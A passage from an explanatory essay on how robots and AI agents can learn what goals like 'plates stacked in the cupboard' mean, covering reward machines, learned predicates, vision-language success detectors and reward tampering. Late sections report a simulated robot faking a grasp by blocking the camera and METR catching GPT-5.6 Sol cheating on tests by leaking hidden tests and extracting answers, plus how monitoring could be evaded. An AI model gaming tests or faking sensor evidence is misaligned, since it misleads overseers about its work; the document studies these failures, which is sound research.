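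Each new task also took a lot of practice, between 2.5 million and 20 million steps. At ten steps a second, a robot arm would need about 23 days to complete 20 million steps.

Writing a reward machine may be easier than learning what its symbols mean. Li, Klassen and colleagues gave two language models English descriptions of the four grid tasks, with five attempts at each. OpenAI's o3 wrote a correct reward machine every time. The older GPT-4o did so for three tasks, but got a single arrow wrong in all five attempts at the task with six objects. The language models only had to specify how the symbols relate to each other, because the agent's own networks connected the symbols to the data.

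### The plates as a reward machine

Let P mean that all six plates are in the cupboard in one stack and the gripper is clear. P combines eight propositions: one for each plate, one for the stack and one for the gripper. Two other propositions are that the door is shut and that something is broken. The machine starts in the state "working".

| From | Condition | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | P, door open, nothing broken | Stacked | 0 |
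| Stacked | Not P, door open, nothing broken | Working | 0 |
| Stacked | Door shut, nothing broken | Done | 1 |
| Working or stacked | Something broken | Failed | −1 |

In all other cases, the machine stays in its current state and gives no reward. The machine partly solves the closed-door problem because the robot checks the stack while the door is open and the machine's state records the result, so shutting the door on an empty cupboard earns no reward. But if the stack collapses just as the door closes, the machine still moves to "done".

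The progress signals work less well with this machine. Suppose all six plates are on the table and each is ten steps from its place. Leaving the stacking aside, each plate has a progress value of 0.74. The rule for "and" takes the lowest of these values, which is also 0.74. But the whole job takes 60 steps, so the true value is only 0.97⁶⁰, or about 0.16. Li, Klassen and colleagues prove that this rule can overestimate progress but never underestimate it. When the robot puts away the first plate, the lowest value stays at 0.74 because five plates are still out, so the robot earns no extra reward for that plate or the next four.

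A better machine would have a separate state for each number of plates put away, so that each plate moves it one state closer to the end. Seven states are enough if the robot handles the plates in a fixed order, but if it may take them in any order, the machine needs 64, one for each possible set of plates in the cupboard.

The agent has learned "plate 3 is in the cupboard" as a single unit rather than as a relation between any plate and a cupboard, so a seventh plate would require a new proposition and new labels. Li, Klassen and colleagues leave symbols for objects and relations to future work.

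### Symbols that come from the robot's skills

A robot can also start with its skills and form only the symbols it needs for planning. George Konidaris and colleagues developed this approach in papers including *From Skills to Symbols* (2018). The earlier *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (2015) defines a symbol as the name of a test together with the set of states that pass it. A symbol's meaning is therefore a set of states, like φ's satisfaction set, but the robot's skills determine which sets get names.

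To plan with a given set of skills, an agent needs symbols for the states in which each skill can start and the states in which it may end. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez proved in 2014 that these symbols are necessary and sufficient for such planning. For example, a robot can plan to grasp a plate and then put it on the shelf if placing can start in every state in which grasping may end.

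The robot finds these sets by trying its skills and recording the results. In *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks with Learned Abstract Representations* (2022), a program fits a probability distribution, such as a bell curve, to the results, and the symbol covers everything within five standard deviations of the mean. Suppose the placing skill leaves a plate's centre 12 centimetres from the back wall on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 centimetres. The symbol then covers distances from 10 to 14 centimetres. The owner would also consider a plate 20 centimetres from the wall to be in the cupboard, but the symbol doesn't apply to it.

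Nobody has to label anything, but the robot must run each skill many times. It may not need ready-made skills either, since *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) applies the 2018 procedure to skills a robot discovered for itself.

But the symbols only cover distinctions that affect what the robot can do. If its gripper holds dirty plates as firmly as clean ones, the robot has no reason to form a symbol for "clean", and its owner can't use the robot's symbols to ask for clean plates in the cupboard. According to the 2015 paper, a planner can discard the tests once it has worked out which skills can follow one another. But a robot that has to report whether the plates are away still needs the tests.

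*Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) works in the opposite direction, learning skills from known symbols. Each skill must be able to reach many different states that match the same symbol. A robot trained this way should be able to put a plate anywhere on the shelf, so the owner's meaning of "in" would shape the skill. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) learns first the symbols and then the skills from recorded demonstrations.

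### Letting a model propose the predicates

Recent systems generate candidate predicates with a large pretrained model and use the robot's experience to select among them. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) starts with a set of skills and no predicates. It looks for a successful and a failed attempt at the same skill that its current predicates don't distinguish.

Suppose the robot puts a plate on plate4, then tries the same with plate5 and fails because a fork is lying on it. If the robot's only symbol is "holding a plate", its planner can't tell the two situations apart. The system shows both to the pretrained model and asks for a predicate that separates them, such as "nothing is lying on the plate". The system adds the predicate only if doing so helps explain the recorded attempts as a whole. This should filter out most accidental differences, such as the colour of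 the plate.

The two attempts form a near miss that the robot produced by itself. Yang and colleagues also steer the robot towards such pairs. When choosing what to try next, it can aim for about half of its attempts to fail, and it favours pairs of consecutive skills that it has rarely tried. Yang and colleagues assume that the robot can observe whether each attempt succeeded and that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The first assumption matters more here, because a robot that can tell whether it has stacked a plate already has a success detector for stacking.

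*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses demonstrations instead of trial and error. A language model proposes how each action changes each predicate, for example that picking up a toy makes "the toy is on the table" false. These proposals provisionally label the observations before and after each action, so nobody has to label them by hand. If a classifier can't learn to reproduce the labels, the proposal was probably wrong, so the language model receives this result and tries again.

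Their system also builds predicates with "all" out of simpler ones, such as "no toy is on the table", and can apply them to a different number of objects than it saw in training. In one task, it trained with two toys and was tested with three. Across seven sets of tasks, two of them on real robots, it succeeded two to four times as often as methods that relied only on a pretrained model's suggestions. It also learned three to four times as fast as methods that used only demonstrations. *ExoPredicator* (2025) has a vision-language model propose concepts, turns them into program code, and keeps those that help a planner find plans similar to successful demonstrations and find them with less computation. It simplifies perception, so its results are weak evidence of how well the method would work with camera images.

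All three systems select predicates that help the robot plan or explain its own actions, whether or not they match what the owner meant. Wang and colleagues supply the goal predicates in advance, and the prompt in *ExoPredicator* names the predicate that the robot must make true. The robot can discover for itself that a plate must be clear before it can stack another on top, but someone else has to supply "stacked in the cupboard" and connect it to the data. *SkillWrapper* accepts a goal as an example state and translates it into the predicates it has invented. If none of these predicates distinguishes clean plates from dirty ones, a picture of clean plates in the cupboard gives the robot the same goal as a picture of dirty ones.

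## Can a pretrained vision-language model supply the meaning instead?

A robot may not need to learn "stacked" from its own attempts, because vision-language models train on images and text that include many photographs and descriptions of stacks. An engineer can give such a model the owner's sentence and the robot's camera images, and it may correctly judge whether the sentence is true even though its training data included no images of this kitchen. Engineers use these models in four ways: they measure how similar an image is to a sentence, ask a yes-or-no question, ask for an estimate of progress, or have a model write reward code from an instruction.

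### Comparing a picture with a sentence

The simplest method uses two networks. One turns an image into a vector, called an embedding, and the other turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, is the best-known pair. Training takes a batch of captioned images, raises the similarity between each image and its own caption, and lowers its similarity to all the other captions. A batch of 1,000 images gives 1,000 matching pairs and 999,000 mismatched ones. The usual measure of similarity between vectors v and w is the cosine of the angle between them:

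cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The result is a similarity score, not a probability, so an engineer has to choose a cutoff or compare the owner's sentence with rival sentences. As an invented example, suppose five plates are stacked in the cupboard and the sixth is on the table. The image has a similarity of 0.31 to "all the plates are stacked in the cupboard", 0.30 to "one plate is still on the table" and 0.20 to "the cupboard is empty". A common conversion divides each similarity by a small constant, here 0.01, and compares the exponentials of the results. The owner's sentence then gets a probability of 0.73 against the sentence about the leftover plate, but more than 0.9999 against the one about the empty cupboard. Both comparisons favor the owner's sentence even though it is false, and the second is nearly certain only because it leaves out the sentence about the leftover plate.

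One vector has to summarise the whole scene, so a single misplaced plate may change it very little. Chen mentions a robotics version, RoboCLIP, which scores a whole attempt against a sentence or a demonstration video without retraining the underlying network.

### Asking a yes-or-no question

Newer models process the image and the words together. They turn patches of the image into vectors, combine them with the vectors for the words, and output a score for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The words can therefore affect which parts of the image influence the scores, whereas CLIP computes the image's vector without using the sentence.

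Chen's detector, RoboJev, uses the scores z₁ for "true" and z₀ for "false". Leaving out two tiny corrections, it computes

P(success) = exp(z₁/T) / (exp(z₀/T) + exp(z₁/T))

where T is a constant that Chen fitted on separate videos and set to 0.9. If z₁ is 3 and z₀ is 1, the probability is about 0.90. The prompt asks whether the robot had completed the instruction by the end of the attempt.

The last image is often not enough to judge whether a task succeeded. On videos from unfamiliar laboratories, RoboJev scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time with ten frames, but only 78% with just the final frame. In the kitchen, an earlier frame might show a plate sliding behind the toaster.

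### How often is the answer right?

Plain accuracy can make a poor detector look good. The detector RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested it on 30 successes and 30 failures from the same project. The detector labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. *FailBench* therefore reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, which is 50% for a detector that always gives the same answer.

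The benchmark contains 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally. Of the 13 models tested, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average balanced accuracy, at 77%, followed by the open model Gemma-4-31B at 75%. The older GPT-4o reached 69%.

One source consists of 30 staged household episodes in which the robot always fails, so every "success" label is a false positive. Gemini 3 Flash labeled 18 of the 30 as successes, Gemma labeled eight, and RoboReward-8B, a model trained to score robots, labeled all of them. The sample is small, and Gemini's count fell to 13 in a later run with more deterministic settings. But Gemma's written reasoning suggests a similar tendency on other tasks. In one episode, an apple fell before it reached a bowl, yet Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside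 the bowl. When its reasoning was uncertain, Gemma tended to label the episode a success. Longer reasoning did not solve the problem, since Gemma's wrong answers came with more reasoning on average than its right ones.

Chen tested newer models on three sets of videos. The table's first two columns of figures give balanced accuracy, the first for the SO-101, a robot arm, and the second for eight other combinations of laboratory, robot and camera. The third column gives ordinary accuracy on public videos whose outcome a person could judge.

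| Model | SO-101 (268 attempts) | Other labs and robots (459) | Public videos (135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% | 92.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% | 94.1% |
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% | 93.3% |

RoboJev had an advantage because it received ten frames and the others received only four. Chen also inspected the test sets while developing RoboJev. The differences on the public videos amount to one or two videos.

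Both studies include attempts from ArmnetBench, a collection of SO-101 recordings. Gemini 3 Flash scored 71% and Gemma 78% on Navasardyan and colleagues' selection, while GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% on Chen's. This suggests progress, but the two selections cover different tasks and policies. Both studies also use held-out videos from the Robometer project, where the newer models did no better. Gemini 3 Flash scored 83% on one selection and GPT-6 Astra scored 77.8% on the other.

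These percentages affect whether the robot can report success. Suppose the earlier robot, which gives a probability of 0.7 that the plates are away, opens the door and asks GPT-6 Astra. If the model is equally accurate on successes and failures, a "yes" at 93.3% accuracy raises the probability to 0.97. At 77.8% accuracy, a "yes" raises it only to 0.89, which is below the owner's threshold of 0.95, so the robot would have to look again.

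### More cameras and closer views

A second camera can show whether the gripper is holding a plate, but only if the model combines the two views. Navasardyan and colleagues describe a failed attempt to pick up grapes. One camera made the grapes appear to be between the gripper's jaws, while two others showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views but incorrectly answered "success".

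Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER models reason about scenes and direct other models that move the robot. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Graesser and Xu (2026) report better reasoning across cameras and show the model detecting when a pen is in its holder. However, their single-camera and multi-camera tests use different examples, and they warn that the scores are not comparable, so these tests can't show how much a second camera helps.

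In Chen's data, the model from which he built RoboJev scored 87.7% on the SO-101 videos with four frames from the main camera. It scored 88.1% with ten frames and the final images from two other cameras. The comparison is rough because the wording of the prompt also changed, but the extra images clearly didn't make a large difference.

Zooming in helped somewhat more. Navasardyan and colleagues had a model draw a box around the part of the scene that would determine the outcome, then gave the detector only that part. Gemini 3 Flash's average rose from 77.3% to 79.7%. Zooming in corrected 223 answers but made 160 correct ones wrong. In one simulated source the gain was almost 11 points, probably because the decisive object took up little of the original image.

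Cropping the image to the cupboard would make the stack of plates easier to inspect but would cut out the plate on the table. The robot could use the crop to check the stack and the full image to look for plates elsewhere.

### Estimating progress

A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a robot that has moved five plates from one that has moved none, so an engineer can instead ask what percentage of the task is complete. *SOLE-R1* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro the previous image, the current image and the previous estimate. It warns the model that the previous estimate may be wrong and that progress can go down, and tells it to estimate low when in doubt. For the plates, the estimate should rise with each plate added to the stack and fall if the stack collapses.

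*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,831 videos with human-checked labels, using a scale from 1 (no success) to 5 (every requirement met). The paper's own model, RoboReward-8B, had the lowest average error at 0.665 points, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, 0.851 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. All these models date from 2025 or the start of 2026.

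Most robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues made failures from them by either changing a video's instruction or cutting the video short. A video of someone stacking plates in a cupboard could become a failed attempt to stack bowls, or a partial success that ends after the fourth plate. Without these near misses, the average error of a smaller version of the model rose from 0.845 to 1.45.

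They also tested the scores as rewards for a real robot arm, which had to put a toy monkey on a towel or open a drawer. After training, the arm had 20 attempts at each task.

| Source of reward | Monkey on towel | Drawer open |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The arm thus learned something from the vision-language model's judgements, though it learned more from a person's. A model with a small average error may still be unreliable at judging whether a task is finished. When Navasardyan and colleagues asked models to label 100 of the RoboReward videos as success or failure, RoboReward-8B scored 71% and Gemini 3 Flash 86%.

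Estimating fine-grained progress is still hard. In Google DeepMind's newest figures, reported in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), the model assigns a video frame to the correct one of five progress bands 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It is better at finding the moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average distance of 0.96 seconds. These results come from the company's own tests.

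Even perfect classification into these bands wouldn't show whether all six plates had been cleared. The top band runs from 80% to 100%, and five plates out of six is 83%, so a robot that stopped on reaching the top band would leave the last plate on the table.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) measures a more practical quantity, how often a robot ends a step too early or too late. Across eight long tasks on two types of robot, it attributes a failure rate of 4% to such errors when Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 directed the robot, and 6% when the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Wrong plans caused more failures, at 9% and 25.5% respectively. The 4% depends on how often the robot got into situations that were hard to judge, so it is not a success detector's error rate on a balanced test.

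### Turning preferences into reward code

The owner may watch the robot finish a stack and say, "Blue one at the bottom instead." The owner doesn't mention the cupboard or the other five plates, or even use the word "plate". A language model can fill in these details and write a program that rewards the new arrangement.

Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, in *ROSETTA*, built such a system for everyday remarks about a robot's last attempt. It works in three steps:

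- OpenAI's GPT-4o receives images and data from the attempt, along with the earlier remarks, and rewrites the new remark as a full instruction. In "no, get it to the center", it has to work out that "it" is a ball and "the center" is the centre of a target. It also has to retain an earlier request that the robot start further back.
- GPT-4o then divides the task into stages and adds details. For "nestle the ball into the bin", the plan asks for the ball to be in a corner of the bin, within a tight tolerance.
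- Another OpenAI model, o1-mini, writes the reward program and checks it against a list of common mistakes.

Reinforcement learning then trains policies on several versions of the program, and the person picks the one they like best from videos.

For the plates, the system might write

R = n/6 + m/5 + b

where n is the number of plates in the cupboard and m is the number of plates that rest directly on another plate. The term b is 1 if all six plates form one stack with the blue one at the bottom, and 0 otherwise. Here the language model would have supplied more than a translation, since it would also have decided how much each part of the request counts and how far off-centre a plate may be.

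Srivastava, Wang and colleagues tested ROSETTA on 116 preferences in 35 sequences, across five simulated environments. Some preferences were about the goal, and others were about how the task was done, such as "way too fast". Hired annotators gave the preferences and judged the resulting videos. Satisfaction was 86%, and the trained policies had an average success rate of 87%. Robotics experts who read the reward code rated its match with the stated preference at 78%. ROSETTA did better than two earlier systems, Eureka and Text2Reward, on most types of preference, but not on the simple corrections those systems were designed for.

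The success rate measures whether the robot achieves the goal in the generated code, which may not be what the person wants. When the researchers removed the step that rewrites the person's remark, policies often had higher success rates. Without that step, the system made only small changes to the old reward, so the robot kept succeeding at something the person no longer wanted. The researchers therefore also asked people whether they were satisfied.

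The generated code reads positions and speeds from the simulator. A real kitchen has no variables that store these values, so a newer language model would have the same problem, even though it would probably write better code than o1-mini. Somebody would still have to supply detectors for n, m and b, as in the formal systems that Cohen and colleagues survey. A vision-language model that answers questions about each plate might work as a detector.

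### Which weak points remain in current models?

Older vision-language models had a reputation for confusing left with right, miscounting and ignoring the word "not". The evidence on current models is uneven and doesn't establish that they have all of these weaknesses.

Spatial relations are no longer a general obstacle. Two of Chen's SO-101 tasks required the robot to put a ring on a peg or unclip a cable. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both had a balanced accuracy of 96% on these 80 attempts. Gemma did worse with ambiguous positions. When a toy lay at the mouth of a drawer, its reasoning included the question of whether the toy was in the drawer or just at it, but no answer, and its final output was "success". Part of that difficulty comes from the instruction, as with the plate that sticks out over the shelf.

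Graesser and Xu give one counting example, in which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 correctly identified two hammers, one pair of scissors, one paintbrush and six pliers. The previous version got several of these wrong. The company chose this picture for an announcement, and one picture isn't enough to establish an error rate. Tools laid out separately are also easier to count than white plates in a stack, where only the rims may be visible.

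In the same picture, which contained no wheelbarrow or drill, the new model pointed to neither, but the previous version pointed to a wheelbarrow. Recognising an absence is related to negation, but it is simpler than judging "no plate is outside the cupboard". FailBench and RoboReward report their main scores by data source, so a model could handle negation badly without a visible effect on its score. It is therefore unclear whether current models still handle negation badly. There is better evidence that they have trouble with paraphrases. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) finds that reward models can give contradictory rewards for the same attempt when the instruction is reworded. Chen calls this a known failure of such models but did not test RoboJev for it.

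Hidden objects, such as plates behind a closed door, still limit every model. Chen left the 65 ambiguous public videos out of his accuracy figures, so the 92% to 94% in the table applies only to cases where the evidence was visible. Hansen and Xu say Gemini Robotics ER 2 now judges success from continuous video instead of still images, which could help when an object goes out of view partway through.

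The strongest evidence against relying on pretrained models concerns small physical differences. Navasardyan and colleagues included 124 steps from assembly work in which success could depend on whether a part was aligned or properly gripped. On these steps, the 13 models averaged 52%, barely above chance, and the best reached 60%. A vote among the three strongest detectors reached 55%, which was no better than the best single model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were not among the 13, and they may not do as badly, given their good results on rings and cables. For the plates, the comparable case is a plate that looks flat but rests on a fork.

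### Does the robot still need its own data?

These results could mean that the experience people have recorded in pictures and text is enough for recognition, and the robot only needs a camera. They could also mean that the robot still has to use its own cameras, body and sense of touch to calibrate what it takes from the pretrained model.

The poor results of specialised training support the borrowed-experience reading. All five failure detectors in FailBench scored below the general-purpose models they were built from, though two of the differences were tiny. Chen trained RoboJev on 52,598 recorded attempts, yet on other laboratories' robots it scored 78.2%, against 79.4% for the model he started from. More recordings of other robots may therefore add little to what a model has already learned from people's pictures about recognising plates in an unfamiliar kitchen.

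On the SO-101, by contrast, the same training raised balanced accuracy from 88.1% to 95.2%. Some of the training recordings came from the same physical set-up as the test. Training also made the predicted probabilities more reliable on this robot. Chen grouped the predictions by size and compared each group's average with its actual success rate. The average gap was 3 percentage points on the SO-101 but 15 on the other robots, where RoboJev often gave probabilities that were too low.

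A modest number of local examples is enough to correct such a gap. Suppose the detector gives a probability of about 0.6 on 40 evenings, and the owner finds the plates put away on 34 of them. The robot should then treat an output of 0.6 as 0.85. It would keep the borrowed concept of a stack and adjust only how it interprets the detector's probabilities for this camera and kitchen. Chen likewise suggests using labelled examples from the new setting to choose a threshold.

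The evidence fits a combination of the two readings. Pretraining supplies the general categories and often the right verdict, while local data show when the verdict is reliable enough to act on. Dangerous work still requires caution even when the detector is well calibrated, and Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical applications.

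Calibration can't recover a difference that the image doesn't show, such as whether a plate is resting on the stack or leaning on the wall. Touch might reveal it. Four of the sources in FailBench include recordings of forces or sound, but Navasardyan and colleagues gave the models only images and instructions, so they could not measure how much those signals would help. A kitchen robot could use a vision-language model to find the stack, then press lightly on the top plate to feel whether it rocks.

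## What if the agent learns the sensor pattern and not the fact behind it?

The owner wants the plates in the cupboard, but training can only reward the robot for sensor readings that look like plates in the cupboard. On most evenings this makes no difference, because the usual way to get those readings is to put the plates away. It matters once the robot finds another way, such as holding a photograph of a full cupboard in front of its camera.

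### A photograph in front of the camera

A reward on observations, r(o), depends only on the sensor data. Here it is 1 if the success detector accepts the camera image and 0 otherwise. A utility on states, u(s), measures how good the actual state of the world is. Here it is 1 if the state is in Sat(φ), the set of states that satisfy the plates requirement, and 0 otherwise.

| What the robot does | r(o) | u(s) |
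|---|---|---|
| Stacks the plates in the cupboard and looks at them | 1 | 1 |
| Stacks the plates, but shuts the door before the camera sees them | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves the plates on the table and holds up the photograph | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Holding up the photograph maximises r(o) without changing u(s), and it is quicker than stacking the plates. If stacking takes 12 actions, holding up the photograph takes one, and every action multiplies future reward by 0.9, then stacking is worth 0.9¹², or about 0.28, and holding up the photograph is worth 0.9.

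The robot can't receive u(s) directly, but it can use its history h of actions and observations to compute the expected utility, which equals the probability that φ is true. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.1 to the plates being away, and then holds up the photograph. As with the closed door, the image doesn't depend on where the plates are, so the probability and the expected utility both stay at 0.1, even though the reward on observations is now 1.

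This works only because the history includes the robot's own action. If a guest had taped a poster over the cupboard while the robot was charging, the robot might raise its estimate to 0.9 and be wrong. A utility defined on states removes the robot's reason to cause perceptual errors, but it doesn't prevent them.

### Preferring an observation or preferring a state

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience that engineers also use to build agents, allows both kinds of goal. The agent has a probabilistic model of how hidden states cause its observations. In an example from *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), a feeling of warmth is the observation and the temperature of the heat source is the hidden state. Instead of a reward, the agent has a preference distribution P*, which gives high probability to whatever it should bring about. A designer can define this distribution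 over observations or over the agent's internal states (Mazzaglia et al., 2022, *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*).

The agent scores each plan by its expected free energy, and lower is better. One part of the score is the risk, which measures how far the predicted outcomes Q are from the preferred ones:

risk = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x) / P*(x))

Here x is either an observation or a state, depending on the designer's choice. Suppose P* assigns 0.99 to the full cupboard and 0.01 to everything else. Stacking the plates works 90% of the time, and the camera then shows the result correctly. Holding up the photograph produces the right image 99% of the time but leaves the plates on the table.

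| Plan | Risk, with preferences over observations | Risk, with preferences over states |
|---|---|---|
| Stack the plates | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Hold up the photograph | 0 | 4.61 |

With preferences over observations, the agent picks the photograph. With preferences over states, it stacks the plates. (The full score also counts the information that a plan would provide, which this example ignores.)

Preferences over observations are easier to specify because they only require snapshots of the environment in the correct state, as Mazzaglia and colleagues note. Preferences over states require the designer to know the preferred states and the agent's model in advance. According to *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024), state preferences are convenient mainly when the designer already knows some aspects of the environment's states and has built them into the model.

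A designer can also start with preferred observations and let the agent infer the preferred states from them. But if the agent believes that one in five images of a full cupboard comes from a photograph, the inferred preferences assign a probability of 0.2 to holding up a photograph.

Mazzaglia and colleagues stress that an agent's internal states exist to explain its sensor data and need not correspond to the states of the environment. A network that learns its internal states could therefore form a single state that covers both a full cupboard and a photograph of one, because both produce the same image. A preference for that state would in effect be a preference for the sensor pattern.

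Experiments on active inference do little to show how serious this problem is. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) report that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify preferences. They compared four specifications in a grid world and found that with intermediate goals, the agent performed better but learned less about its environment. They focused on agents that observe the state directly and so can't mistake a picture for a cupboard.

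### Strawberries and apricots

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the general problem in *Goal-concept identification* (2016), an article on the online encyclopedia Arbital. He asks how to communicate a simple goal such as "give me a strawberry" to a highly capable AI, so that a plastic strawberry doesn't count. He excludes side effects, such as the AI robbing someone of their strawberries, and philosophical doubts about what "strawberry" should mean.

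One obvious method is to show the AI objects that a teacher has labeled as strawberries or other things, but the AI receives only pixels from a webcam. In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, Yudkowsky (2016) points out that the teacher's label is about the physical strawberry that causes the pixels. An AI that takes the label to be about the pixels themselves has learned a sensory goal concept instead of a causal one, and might meet its goal by putting a picture in front of the webcam. Yudkowsky proposes testing any solution by building an agent that could fake its own sensor data and showing that it pursues the real object anyway.

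In the comments, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that it is hard to think clearly about such problems, or even tell which are real, without saying what goals and concepts are and roughly what the whole AI system looks like. Yudkowsky answered that a concept sorts states of the world into positive and negative instances, and that a goal concept describes the set of worlds the agent tries to bring about. This is close to a satisfaction set. Christiano then asked how communicating a goal concept differs from communicating a goal. Yudkowsky more or less agreed that the problem is a special case of teaching an AI what outcomes people want, where the outcomes seem simple to us.

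Christiano's objection is strongest for a network that maps images directly to arm movements. Yudkowsky conceded that the idea of a separate goal is less definite for such a network. An engineer can't look up whether its goal is plates or pictures of plates, and may only be able to observe what it does when both are available.

Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes how the difference could stay hidden during training. A person presses a reward button whenever they see an apricot on a plate. The AI could also get the reward by making a fake apricot, taking control of the button, changing what the button sends, or taking over the signal directly. The article turns this into a small formal problem:

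- The variables E₁, …, Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ = 1 means that the apricot is on the plate.
- During training, the designer limits the agent's actions so that only E₁ to Eₘ can vary. The rest stay at 0, and under those conditions the reward always equals E₁.
- Later, the agent can take a wider range of actions. Some of them change the remaining variables and produce reward while E₁ = 0, with less effort than a real apricot needs.

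In a kitchen version, the robot's arm is too short to reach the camera during training, so every reward comes from real plates. The owner then fits a longer arm. The training record doesn't show whether the robot will use it to reach the top shelf or to hold up a photograph to the camera. According to the article, nobody had tested the formal version.

### Why more examples may not help

Let H₁ be the hypothesis that the label "success" means plates in the cupboard, and H₂ the hypothesis that it means an image that looks like plates in the cupboard. After training data D, Bayes' rule gives

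P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)

If both hypotheses predict every label, the last fraction is 1, however many examples D contains. More images from the same camera don't favour either hypothesis unless they include a case where the two disagree.

The owner could create such a case by holding up a photograph and labelling it a failure. That would refute H₂, but not a third hypothesis, H₃, that "success" means whatever makes the owner press the button. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* traces the chain of causes from a strawberry farm to the strawberry, the person who sees it, and the button they press. The person wants the labels to refer to strawberries, but a concept from later in the chain can fit the labels better because it also accounts for mistakes. For example, if the person slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry,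 that label can fit a hypothesis about the button but not one about strawberries.

Even one labelling mistake can strongly favour H₃. Suppose the owner labels 100 scenes and gets one wrong because a reflection looked like the sixth plate. If H₁ allows for random errors in 1% of labels, the probability of these labels under H₁ is 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. If H₃ includes an accurate model of what fools the owner, their probability under H₃ is 1, so the data favour H₃ by about 270 to 1.

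A preference for simpler hypotheses could offset this. If each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its prior probability, nine extra bits are enough to cancel one mistake. A model of the owner's eyesight takes far more than nine bits. But a capable agent may already have such a model for other reasons, and then referring to it takes only a few bits. According to the same Arbital article, the problem might therefore appear only once the AI understands the person who labels its data.

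The agent can't resolve the question by experiment either. If it presses the button itself to test whether that counts as success, it receives the success signal, which supports H₃. Arbital suggests that it should instead ask, in words, whether the person meant strawberries or things that people take for strawberries. Another proposal is for the agent to stay close to the training examples, for instance by always buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. A designer could also forbid any concept of "strawberry" that depends on the agent's model of the person. The agent might then learn a complicated property of the object that happens to track what fools people, although the article doesn't treat this approach as hopeless.

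This argument assumes that training selects the most accurate predictor of the labels and that the agent can find it. Neither is certain for a real network. A pretrained vision-language model has also learned a concept of plates from human text and images, which may make H₁ much more probable than H₃ before the owner labels anything. If so, the argument implies that H₁'s advantage comes from the pretraining and not from the owner's labels.

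### A robot hand and a programming test

In an early case from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's judgements of short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The robot didn't need to understand cameras or people to do this, because training reinforced whatever movements the judges approved. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

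Current software agents are a more elaborate case. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on programming tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. On its standard set-up, METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had evaluated. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

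The estimated time horizon depends mostly on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. Still, the estimate rises more than twentyfold if one accepts the test result without asking how the model got it. Here, the test result is the observation, and the fact behind it is whether the model solved the task.

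The figures don't show what the model had learned about what the tasks meant. A model that extracts a hidden answer may recognise that nobody wanted this, as o3 did when METR asked about its plans. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

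METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was open, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would detect worse tendencies too. METR could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less visibly, since those models might have learned to evade detection. Reports from a monitoring system are observations too, and training that rewards clean reports could teach a model to hide its cheating rather than stop.

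### Utility over a learned model

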